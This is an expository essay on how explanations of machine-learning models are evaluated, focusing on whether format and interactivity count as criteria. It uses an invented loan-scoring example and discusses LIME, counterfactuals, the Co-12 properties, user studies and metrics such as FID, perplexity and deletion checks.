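# Format and Interactivity in the Evaluation of AI Explanations: Criteria, Metrics and User Studies

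## What is being evaluated, and the three kinds of evaluation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of ways to tell people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. The field has grown quickly. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, but no agreed strategy for judging such methods. An explanation can fail because it misdescribes the model or because its readers cannot use it. Whether they can use it may depend on whether it is a table, a chart or a paragraph, and whether it is static or interactive. Researchers have not settled whether presentation should count when they judge an explanation method, or how to measure it.

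### What an explanation method takes in and gives out

Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. An explanation method is a procedure that produces one. In their notation, a model *f* turns an input *x* into a prediction *f(x)*, and a method *e* produces either a local explanation of that prediction, *e(f(x))*, or a global explanation of the whole model, *e(f)*. Most of the methods in their survey explain single predictions.

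Take an invented lender that scores applicants by simple addition. Every £10,000 of income adds 1 point, every £5,000 of debt takes 1 away, every four years in employment add 1, and age has no effect. The lender approves a loan at 3 points or more. One applicant, aged 35, earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has worked for four years:

score = 3 (income) − 2 (debt) + 1 (years employed) + 0 (age) = 2

The lender refuses her, and she asks why.

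One possible answer is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence on the output. A feature is a single piece of the input, such as a column in a table, a word in a text or a patch of an image. For this applicant the attribution is +3, −2, +1 and 0, and it is exact because the model is just a sum. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, point out that even a linear model like this one needs some explanation to mediate between its internal state and a user's understanding.

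A neural network offers no such list to read off, so a method has to estimate one. The best-known early example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any classifier whatever its inner workings. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching pieces of it off (dropping words, greying out image patches) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies that stay close to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

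L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in the neighbourhood of the input, π defines that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, for instance a cap on the number of features. The weights of *g* are the attribution. They are an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

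The applicant may care more about what to do next than about which factors counted. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured an offer. Their ideal is the "closest possible world", the smallest change that gives the other result. They add that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one, since some things are easier for people to change than others. The applicant above could reach 3 points with £10,000 more income, £5,000 less debt or four more years in work, but no change in her age would get her there. Which of the three changes is closest depends on how one weighs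 a pound of income against a pound of debt or a year of employment.

### Content, format and interactivity

The lender can show her the attribution in several ways. A highlighted table would look like this, with bold type standing in for colour:

| Feature | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | **+3** |
| Debt | £10,000 | **−2** |
| Years employed | 4 | **+1** |
| Age | 35 | 0 |

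A bar chart carries the same numbers as lengths:

```
                    −2   −1    0   +1   +2   +3
Income, £30,000                |███████████████
Debt, £10,000        ██████████|
Employed, 4 years              |█████
Age, 35                        |
```

Two sentences do the same: "Your income of £30,000 added 3 points and your four years in work added 1. Your debt of £10,000 took away 2, and your age, 35, made no difference." Finally, the lender could show her a panel of four sliders, set to her income, debt, years employed and age, with the points beside each slider and a total that changes as she moves them.

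The content of an explanation is the information it gives about the model. When the slider panel opens, all four displays have the same content. Format is the way that content is presented, including its order and layout and whether it appears as a table, chart, highlighting or text. Interactivity is how far a user can question, steer or correct the explanation, and only the slider panel has any. Format and interactivity are together called presentation properties in the following sections. Nauta and colleagues include both in their list of twelve qualities of an explanation, as Composition and Controllability.

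Researchers often vary the format of an explanation without mentioning it. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, showed one set of LIME weights as a bar chart and, beside it, as coloured words in the original text.

Content and format are harder to separate in practice than in theory. If the applicant drags the income slider to £40,000 and sees the total rise to 3, she has seen a counterfactual that the table did not state, so using the panel has added to its content. An experiment that compares sliders with a table therefore changes both format and content, unless the researchers give the table's readers the same extra information. A change of format can also remove content, as it would if the lender's text read "your income helped a good deal" and left out the numbers.

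### Correctness and plausibility

Correctness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does; many papers call it faithfulness or fidelity. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to people. If the lender told the applicant that her age had lowered her score by 2 points and her debt had not lowered it at all, the explanation would be incorrect, even though a bar chart could display it as clearly as a correct one.

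An explanation can look wrong and still describe a classifier correctly, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. When it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, LIME highlighted patches of the snowy background. Snow looks like a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf, but the explanation was correct because the classifier did rely on snow. A heatmap centred on the animal's muzzle would have seemed more sensible but would have been false.

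Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing any explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and no comparison group viewed the same pictures twice without explanations, so part of the shift may come from the second look. The case still shows why an implausible explanation can be valuable. Pinto and Paquette treat an explanation that is faithful but implausible as evidence of a fault in the model.

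An onlooker who sees only the odd heatmap, however, cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Ribeiro and colleagues knew because they had built the bad classifier themselves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue that no test of faithfulness should rely on people's judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could make that judgement would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. They worry that a judge might mistake a convincing but false explanation of a reoffending score for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that correctness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Researchers still cannot observe correctness directly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models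 with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on proxies based on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the usual classification of the possible tests, based on who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users while they do the real task. For the loan model, researchers could give explanations to the lender's own appeals officers and count how many mistaken refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to include a demanding baseline, which is how well the officers do with explanations written by other people. The method is slow and expensive, but it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose.

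Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task. Researchers might recruit lay people online, show them the bar chart for a few invented applicants and ask which other applicants the lender would approve. Such studies are cheaper and larger, and let the experimenter isolate one factor, such as time pressure, that would vary in a working loan office.

Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. It uses a formal definition as a proxy for the explanation's quality, and a computer calculates the score. For the loan model, one could count the features with non-zero points, which gives a size of three. One could also set the applicant's income to zero, rerun the model and check that her score falls by the 3 points in the attribution. This deletion check uses only the numbers, so the table, bar chart and sentences all get the same result.

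Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed proxies, the basis of this last kind, most appropriate for a class of models that researchers have already validated with people, for instance in human-grounded experiments. With the size count, for example, researchers can claim that cutting the loan model from four features to three is an improvement without recruiting anybody, but only if earlier studies have found that people follow short additive scores better than long ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept computed tests for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Whether computed scores track how well users perform is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

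In practice, few papers test explanations with users, and even fewer with domain experts. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing. User studies appeared in 22%, and fewer than a quarter of those involved domain experts, or about one in twenty of all the papers reviewed.

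Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues have a reason besides cost for leaving people out of evaluations. They hold that user studies favour simple explanations that match expectations, and so penalise methods that reflect the model more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg extend this concern to studies of real tasks. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better because they could recognise wrong answers from the highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights would be related to the model's reasoning. I think this example limits what such a study can prove about correctness, though the users' decisions would still be better.

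### Forward simulation

Of the human-grounded tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, forward simulation matters most for later sections. Participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers measure understanding by the accuracy of these predictions. For example, a participant who has studied the first applicant's table might then be given a new applicant, aged 60, who earns £50,000, owes £15,000 and has worked for four years. The points are 5 − 3 + 1 + 0 = 3, so the correct prediction is that the lender approves the loan, even if the participant thinks it unwise.

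When participants must predict a model's output, showing them the explanation for the same case can spoil the test because the explanation may contain the answer. LIME's does when it displays the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the explained cases separate from the test cases. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted again. The gain in accuracy between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations. The researchers also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that participants could not score well by guessing the true label. They tested five methods with 32 trained undergraduates, and most gains were too small to distinguish from chance. In the comparison by type of data, the exception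 was LIME on tabular data, which raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71% across forward and counterfactual tests combined.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and its output and say what must change to obtain a different output. Hase and Bansal instead asked participants to predict the model's output on an edited input. The approach has since spread to language models, where *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to attributions put into words and to the reasons models give for their own answers.

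*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the recent study closest to the loan example. Its 340 participants simulated models of wine quality and mushroom edibility. Some saw a table of weights with bars, some a decision tree, and some a mixture. People did worse on counterfactual tasks than on forward ones. Weights helped most with the wine data, where the attributes behaved roughly linearly, and rules helped most with the mushroom data. A table of weights and a decision tree differ in content as well as appearance, so these results cannot be attributed to format.

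Pinto and Paquette regard forward simulation as a test of both faithfulness and intelligibility, because participants succeed only if the explanation is true to the model and they can follow it. A poor score is therefore ambiguous. When participants mispredict the lender's decisions, the explanation may be false or they may have misread it. To learn about format from such a test, researchers have to keep the four numbers the same and change only how they are presented.

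## Do format and interactivity belong among the criteria?

Researchers have proposed more criteria for explanations than anyone could apply. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar at Dagstuhl, describes a preliminary count by Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth. He found nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, but warned that many of the terms are synonyms or overlap. Some lists of criteria include format and interactivity, while others deliberately leave them out. Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation is the information a method computes or what a person eventually sees.

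### Where the lists put presentation

Nauta and colleagues drew their twelve properties, the Co-12, from earlier conceptual papers and merged terms that described the same quality. They sorted the properties by whether each mainly concerns an explanation's content, its presentation or its user. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, compared the Co-12 with other frameworks and settled on seven criteria. They used these criteria to classify the computational metrics for explanations proposed in the 362 publications they systematically reviewed. The last column of the table shows how they treated each Co-12 property.

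| Group | Co-12 property | What it describes | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How true the explanation is to the model | Fidelity |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Fidelity |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Consistency |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity |
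| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it tells this output apart from others | Plausibility |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How understandable its features are | Parsimony |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size | Parsimony |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation | left out |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it gives probabilities, and how accurate they are | left out |
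| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs | left out |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs | Plausibility |
| User | Controllability | How far a user can control, correct or interact with it | left out |

The Co-12 therefore puts format and interactivity in different groups. If the lender from the previous section replaces its table of points with a bar chart, the explanation's Composition changes. If it adds sliders, the explanation's Controllability changes, which the Co-12 groups with the user-related properties.

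Nauta and colleagues say that Composition is about how something is explained rather than what is explained. Their examples include using suitable terminology and higher-level concepts, avoiding circular explanations, and comparing decision tables, trees and rules. Some of these involve more than display. If the lender writes "we refused you because your score was too low", the applicant hasn't learned a reason, and changing the layout wouldn't provide one.

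Composition also has no scale from worse to better. The mottos for Compactness and Correctness, "less is more" and "nothing but the truth", each describe a goal, while the motto for Composition, "how something is explained", only names a topic. A bar chart has no more composition than a table, so an evaluator who wants to score them needs another standard, such as how quickly readers find the most important factor. Controllability is easier to grade because an applicant can do more with four sliders than with a printed page, although more control may not leave her better informed. Nauta and colleagues do not expect a method to do well on all twelve properties. They accept any trade-off that its designers can justify, and suggest publishing the results as a radar chart or a consumer label.

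The seven criteria of Dembinsky and colleagues are narrower. Parsimony and Plausibility concern interpretability. The other five are technical: Fidelity, Continuity, Consistency, Coverage and Efficiency. Coverage is whether the method can explain every case, and Efficiency is how fast it runs and how many kinds of model it works on. The reviewers drop Controllability because it is a property of the presentation and not necessarily of the explanation, and because the only way they know to measure it involves users, whom their study sets out to avoid. They drop Composition and "expressive power", which Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec used in 2018, because both describe a format, which they consider unmeasurable. They reject Context as too subjective. They also leave out Confidence, arguing that it is extra information that amounts to a separate explanation and should have to meet the other criteria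 itself.

These reasons differ in strength. The wish to avoid users sets the scope of one review, which still calls human evaluation the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people. The review also acknowledges that Controllability can matter in particular applications. Its claim that nobody can measure Composition is a little too strong, because Nauta and colleagues had found one computed measure of it, which scores how realistic a generated image or text looks. But that measure would not help anyone choose between the lender's table and its chart.

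In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed standard sheets for assessing explanation methods systematically. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, describe the fact sheets as a list of desired social and technical properties, and note that such lists do not specify metrics. A sheet of this kind is useful for recording format because an assessor can write down "bar chart, no interaction" without deciding whether that is good.

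The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) set out four principles. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outcomes ("explanation"), individual users should be able to understand them ("meaningful"), they should correctly reflect how the system produced its output ("explanation accuracy"), and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident ("knowledge limits"). Accuracy and meaningfulness are separate requirements, so a correct attribution that the applicant cannot understand would be accurate but not meaningful. NIST said in its *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the first draft, that the appropriate type of explanation depends on the application, the task and the recipient. That would allow the lender to give an applicant and an auditor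 different explanations.

### The case for leaving presentation out

The argument that presentation belongs to the interface relies on a particular view of explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues treat a method as a function that takes the thing to be explained and returns an output, which a person then interprets. For the loan applicant, the output is the list +3, −2, +1, 0. Whoever runs the lender's website decides whether to draw the list as bars, and could change the drawing without changing the method.

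When the applicant rates an explanation, she rates both the scores and the way they are displayed. Suppose researchers compare two attribution methods, showing one's scores in a polished bar chart and the other's as a bare list of numbers. If people prefer the first, the chart may be the reason. The second method's designers could put their scores in the same chart in an afternoon. A criterion that any competitor can meet by borrowing a plotting routine does little to separate good explanation methods from bad ones.

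*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) suggests postponing the user's side of evaluation rather than dropping it. The paper distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their type allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. Herman proposes that researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can within a chosen type, such as a decision tree, without trying to simplify it. They would then alter it to fit people's cognitive limits, preferences and expertise. Inventors of new methods could evaluate the first step with computed metrics instead of an expensive user study, and others could study the second step across different users and applications.

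The proposal stems from a worry about a feedback loop. Journals and conferences favour the methods that score best with users, other researchers imitate those methods, and the field drifts towards explanations that match what people already expect, without anyone knowing how much faithfulness has been lost.

Nauta and colleagues cite Herman's proposal as a way of putting properties such as correctness and completeness first. The proposal's second step changes the content of an explanation, not just its display. In the example, a researcher removes every node below the tenth level of a decision tree forty levels deep. The smaller tree contains less information about the model and may give different answers for some inputs. Redrawing the lender's table as a bar chart keeps all the information, so the worry about lost faithfulness is a reason to measure the effects of simplification but not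 to put off work on formats like this one.

A second proposal in the same paper shows how far adapting an explanation to its user can go. Herman suggests adding the user's expectations to the quantity that a method minimises, in the term

C Σ (*y*_user − *ŷ*_expl)²

where *y*_user is the output the user expects for a case, *ŷ*_expl is the output the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Take the 60-year-old applicant from the previous section, whom the model gives 3 points, and a user who is sure that someone of that age should get 0. Let C be 0.5 and measure faithfulness by squared error as well. A faithful explanation predicts 3 and pays a penalty of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. One that predicts 2 pays 1 for being unfaithful and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for disappointing the user, or 3 in all, which is the lowest total possible. The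 method would therefore prefer an explanation that implies a refusal, when the lender in fact approved the loan. No choice between a table and a chart could do that.

The Dagstuhl participants also put content first. Stumpf and colleagues report their view that researchers should make sure an explanation is mathematically sound, by checking its fidelity and stability, before they evaluate its quality in user studies. If the lender's method wrongly attributed the decision to the applicant's age, for example, a study comparing tables and charts would show only which format conveys the error more effectively. This view leaves open whether researchers should judge format once the numbers are right.

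### The case for counting it

The better argument for including format and interactivity among the criteria is that presentation changes what people can do with the same information. The simpler one is that Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation, so four numbers in a computer's memory do not yet qualify. But Dembinsky and colleagues define a method's output without reference to its display, and choosing one definition over the other does not settle the question.

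Sokol and Vogt illustrate this with numerals and clocks, citing among others Larkin and Simon's 1987 paper *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Arabic and Roman numerals can express the same quantities, but most people will add 47 and 28 faster than XLVII and XXVIII. A digital clock is better for reading the precise time, while an analogue one makes it easier to follow an interval because people can see it without calculating. From 10:50 to 11:15, the minute hand moves past five of the numbers on the dial, whereas someone reading a digital clock has to subtract across the hour. The two forms in each pair carry equal information, since a person could translate one fully into the other, but they differ in how easily people draw a given inference from them.

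The clocks also show that the better display depends on the question, and the same is probably true of the loan. An applicant can compare two bars at a glance to see whether her debt hurt her more than her job helped. If she wants to check that the points add up to 2, she will probably find the table quicker. A single Composition score for the bar chart would average over these questions and hide the difference. We need experiments, which a later section covers, to tell whether such effects are large enough to matter in practice.

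Presentation can also lead people to false beliefs when the content is true. In their review of earlier studies, Sokol and Vogt mention people who looked at a drawing of a decision tree and thought the feature at its root was the most important. The tree was the model itself, so a computed check of correctness would have found nothing wrong. Only a test with readers could reveal that the drawing had led them to a false belief.

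Participants at Dagstuhl started from a taxonomy that Liao and colleagues published in 2022 and judged it too focused on technical matters. The criteria that Stumpf and colleagues list as missing or badly defined include trust and reliance, the joint performance of people and AI, cognitive load, satisfaction with the explanation, accessibility, modifiability and efficiency, for instance the number of explanations or interactions a person needs. Presentation can affect several of these. A cluttered chart may raise cognitive load, and a well-designed dialogue may get someone to an answer in two questions instead of ten.

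Format itself is not among the missing criteria they name. It appears in their plan for a study of a hiring system, where applicants, hiring managers and others would use six interface designs. The researchers would vary the format and measure fairness judgements, satisfaction and understanding. This division is sensible because cognitive load and understanding are effects on people, whereas having sliders is a property of the explanation. Long lists of criteria tend to mix the two. Speith made a related complaint in his talk when he asked researchers to be clearer about what they measure, since understanding an explanation differs from understanding the output or the model.

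If researchers measured every effect that matters, they might not need to score format separately, but they would still need to record it. Suppose loan applicants misjudge a lender's decisions after seeing a correct attribution. Without a record of how the lender displayed the attribution, nobody could tell whether other researchers had tested the same explanation, or what to change.

### Judging the layers separately

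On Sokol and Vogt's account, both sides can be partly right. They object that researchers treat an explanation system as a single object when its parts do different jobs. They separate a technical layer, which contains the predictive model and the algorithms that extract information from it, from a social layer, which contains the explanatory artefacts, such as charts and interfaces, that show this information to people. Communication protocols connect the two. In the loan example, the technical layer produces the four numbers, and the bar chart is an artefact. The protocol covers whether the lender posts the chart in a letter or lets the applicant ask follow-up questions.

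Evaluators can check the numbers mainly by computation, for example with a deletion check, but they need people to test artefacts and protocols, in a clearly described setting. Sokol and Vogt compare this approach to software engineering, where developers test a component alone, as part of a larger module, and inside the whole application, then ask whether the application meets its users' needs. The lender might check the attribution by computer, test the chart on readers using numbers known to be correct, combine the two, and then find out whether real applicants can act on what they receive.

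The scheme saves effort. Someone who invents a faster way to compute counterfactual explanations would need only computed tests, because Sokol and Vogt think earlier research has already tested that type of explanation thoroughly with people. Someone who invents a new chart would need a user study but no new proof that the numbers are right. Testing the content and its presentation separately also helps to locate faults. An explanation can be dangerous because it communicates incorrect information well, or wasted effort because it communicates correct information badly. If a study reports only one overall result for the finished system, readers can't tell which part to repair.

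Sokol and Vogt's proposal is in some tension with their argument that the results of user studies often fail to carry over from one context to another. If that argument is right, the fact that earlier participants coped well with counterfactuals is only limited evidence that loan applicants will, and an algorithm that produces longer or stranger counterfactuals than earlier ones might need testing with people after all. Testing whole systems as well as parts, as they recommend, partly addresses this problem but reduces the effort saved. They have not yet tried the scheme on a working system, and they admit that methods for evaluating explanation as a conversation over several turns are still largely missing, which leaves the layer that contains interactivity with the fewest tests.

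In *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein divide the process of explaining recommendations, such as films or news articles, into four successive stages. They take these stages from a 2023 framework by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues. In the generation stage, the method identifies the causes it will mention. In the abstraction stage, it produces a structured output, which for the loan would be the list of scores. In the format stage, someone decides how to present this output, and in the communication stage it reaches the user. While reading 1,012 papers for a survey, Wardatzky and colleagues noticed that papers proposing new methods mainly evaluate the first two stages. Papers from human–computer interaction mainly evaluate the last two, often with simulated explanations that no method produced. Few papers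 evaluate the same explanation at all four stages.

Wardatzky and colleagues' framework separates the presentation properties much as the Co-12 does. It lists structure with correctness and size as aspects of the explanation, and puts controllability with trust and satisfaction under user experience, which researchers often measure with questionnaires. A questionnaire would record whether the applicant felt in control, which can differ from how much the sliders let her change. Wardatzky and colleagues currently treat structure as a setting for how the explanation appears, and concede that most methods allow too many suitable formats to test them all with users.

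Wardatzky and colleagues note that researchers can evaluate correctness and completeness at the format stage of the model as well as earlier, which counts against a strict division of labour. Checking them again at this stage is a useful precaution, because an attribution that passed every computed test can still lose information when it is displayed.

### Can the content stay fixed while the display changes?

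The layered approach works only if the display can change without changing the content. A practical test for attributions is that two displays have the same content if a careful reader could recover the scores *a* from either one. The lender's table passes, as do the two sentences that state all four numbers. The bar chart passes if its scale is fine enough to read off whole points. A chart that drew every bar in the same direction would fail because the applicant could not tell that her debt counted against her. A heatmap that used one dark shade for everything above 1 point would also fail, because income at +3 and a factor at +2 would look alike.

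This supports Dembinsky and colleagues in one respect. When a display passes, their fidelity scores lose nothing by ignoring it.

Format is slightly harder to separate from size when the explanation is a set of rules or a tree. Another lender might approve anyone earning at least £40,000, and approve people earning less only if they owe less than £5,000. A tree needs two splits to show this. Written as separate rules, it becomes: approve if income is at least £40,000; approve if income is below £40,000 and debt is below £5,000; refuse if income is below £40,000 and debt is £5,000 or more. The logic is identical, but there are now three rules with five conditions in total. A measure of size that counts splits or conditions would score the two versions differently. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out format but keep size, under Parsimony, and for explanations of this kind size depends partly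 on format.

Interactivity makes the separation harder to maintain. For the original lender, a printed sheet could give the same information as the slider panel. The model adds up points one feature at a time, so if each of the four sliders has ten positions, forty numbers and the approval threshold cover all 10,000 combinations. In a neural network, the effect of debt may depend on income, age and years employed all at once, so the sheet might need to list all 10,000 results. An experimenter who compares sliders with a printed sheet for such a model must give the sheet's readers either less information than the panel offers or more than they can read.

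In a dialogue, the user's questions determine what the system says, so two people can use the same system and receive different content. One applicant asks what would happen if she paid off her debt and learns that her score would rise to 4. Another asks whether his age counted and learns that it did not. A researcher could hold the content fixed by giving someone else a transcript of the first conversation, but that reader would be following another person's questions. Choosing the content is a large part of interactivity, so a comparison that removes this choice also removes part of what it was meant to test.

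A language model can produce content and wording together, which makes them hard to evaluate separately. If the model receives the lender's four scores and puts them into sentences, an evaluator can check the sentences against the scores. When the model writes its own account of a refusal, there may be no such list to check against. Suppose it writes "Her debt was the main concern, despite a steady job", and, when asked for a friendlier version, produces "With a little less debt she would be in a strong position". The second sentence drops the job and adds a claim about what would change the outcome, so it is hard to call the revision a change of format. Common scores for generated text do not separate content from wording either. Nauta and colleagues note that overlap with a reference explanation, a measure of agreement with domain knowledge, also indirectly reflects Composition.

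In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described one way to structure such text. His group has a language model generate an argument for its conclusion as a chain of facts and inferences. The researchers then query the same model to check whether its answers support each fact and inference. Clark would judge the result by whether the facts are right, whether the reasoning is accurate, whether the user can understand it, and whether it helps the user predict the system's answers to other questions. Because the chain consists of separate statements, a designer could show it as a diagram or a numbered list without changing the statements, much as with the lender's scores. The chain gives reasons why the conclusion is valid, but Clark does not claim that it retraces how the model reached its answer. A designer could therefore fix the content,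 check it and redraw it, and it could still misdescribe what the model did.

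## Measuring presentation without users

Researchers have many ways to compute the size of an explanation, but few measures of format or interactivity. Nauta and colleagues searched 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 for measures that need no user study; 49 of these papers only applied or evaluated existing methods. The table shows what they found for format and interactivity, and for size and confidence, which also count as presentation in the Co-12.

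| Property | Measure | Papers | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Perceptual realism | 3 | How closely generated images or text resemble real ones |
| Interactivity | Human feedback impact | 2 | How much an explanation improves after user feedback |
| Size | Size | 39 | The number of features, rules or other parts |
| Size | Redundancy | 3 | How much the parts overlap |
| Size | Counterfactual compactness | 8 | How much of the input has to change |
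| Confidence | Confidence accuracy | 2 | How well the stated uncertainty matches the model's behaviour |

Most authors who address format or interactivity give an argument or an example instead of a quantitative measurement. They say that their heatmaps are crisp, explain their choice of colours, or show one case of a user steering an explanation.

### Realistic images and fluent text

Some methods explain an image classifier by generating artificial images, for instance to show what a part of the network responds to. The usual score for their perceptual realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, converts every real and generated image into a list of numbers. The FID compares the two collections of lists:

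FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average lists for the real and generated images. Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers vary, separately and together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If Inception produced one number per image, the FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the real images had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images had an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The best possible score is zero.

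Nauta and colleagues report that the FID is consistent with human judgement, so it can show that a method's pictures look natural. Using it to judge format assumes that natural-looking pictures explain better, which may be wrong. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a flawless generated photograph of a wolf on a snowy hill could still leave viewers thinking that the animal mattered. A crude picture with the snow outlined in red would probably get a worse FID score but explain the classifier better. The lender cannot use the FID, because there are no real photographs to compare a bar chart with.

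The corresponding measure for text is perplexity. It is low when a language model assigns a high probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the lender writes "Your debt hurt you", and a language model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. Suppose the lender instead writes "Your age hurt you", which is false because her age made no difference. If "age" is as probable as "debt" after "Your", and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity is again 2.83.

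Perplexity can therefore separate fluent text from garbled text. Using it this way relies on the assumption that people can easily follow text that a language model can easily predict, which is less convincing when both texts are competently written. It also does not help the lender choose between sentences and a table. Someone could feed the table's entries to a language model in order, but the resulting perplexity would probably reflect how common such lists are in the model's training data.

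BLEU and ROUGE measure format indirectly, by comparing a generated text with a reference that a person has written or approved. BLEU is based on the share of the generated text's word sequences that appear in the reference, and ROUGE on the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the generated text. Nauta and colleagues note that both correlate with people's judgements of fluency. If the reference is "Your debt lowered your score", the false sentence "Your age lowered your score" matches four of its five words. "You owe too much" matches none, although an applicant might find it clearer. Both measures rely on the reference being well presented, because a text scores lower when its wording departs from the reference.

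### Correctness scores and the display

Measures of correctness are far more common, but they can't fill the gap. The deletion check from the first section, which Nauta and colleagues call single deletion, gives these results for all four features of the loan applicant, whose score is 2:

| Feature deleted | Stated contribution | Score without it | Change caused by the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
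| Income | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Debt | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Years employed | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Age | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The second and fourth columns are identical, so their correlation is 1, the maximum, for the lender's table, bar chart and sentences. The three displays also have the same size of four features, or three without the zero.

A related test, incremental deletion, removes features one at a time, in the order set by their importance scores, and tracks the model's output. Sorting the table of features alphabetically would therefore not change the result.

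An evaluator could make the test cover the display by scoring the numbers that a reader would recover from it. From the faulty chart described earlier, in which every bar points the same way, a careful reader would recover +3, +2, +1 and 0, and the correlation with the true changes would fall to about 0.37. The test would therefore detect lost information. A correct chart and a table would still both score 1, even if people took three times as long to read one of them. This is reasonable for a measure of correctness, but it means that a perfect deletion score is no evidence that an explanation is easy to use.

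Deletion is also less exact for more complicated models. An applicant with no income and an age of zero may be unlike anyone in a neural network's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Researchers sometimes substitute realistic values or retrain the network without the feature, but retraining tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. With either method, the score still does not depend on the explanation's format.

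### Size, redundancy and confidence

The unit of size depends on the kind of explanation. Researchers count the features in an attribution, the rules in a set or the steps along an average path through a decision tree. They count these items because people can hold only so much in mind. Scoring an explanation by its size means assuming that every item takes similar effort to understand and that fewer items are better. The lender could halve the size of its explanation by dropping debt and age, but that would omit the only factor that counted against the applicant. A size score is therefore of little use without a measure of completeness.

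The score can vary with format if it counts words and figures instead. The lender's two sentences contain 29 and the table contains 16, including its header, although both state four contributions. This count does not measure which is easier to read, and it has no obvious equivalent for the length of a bar.

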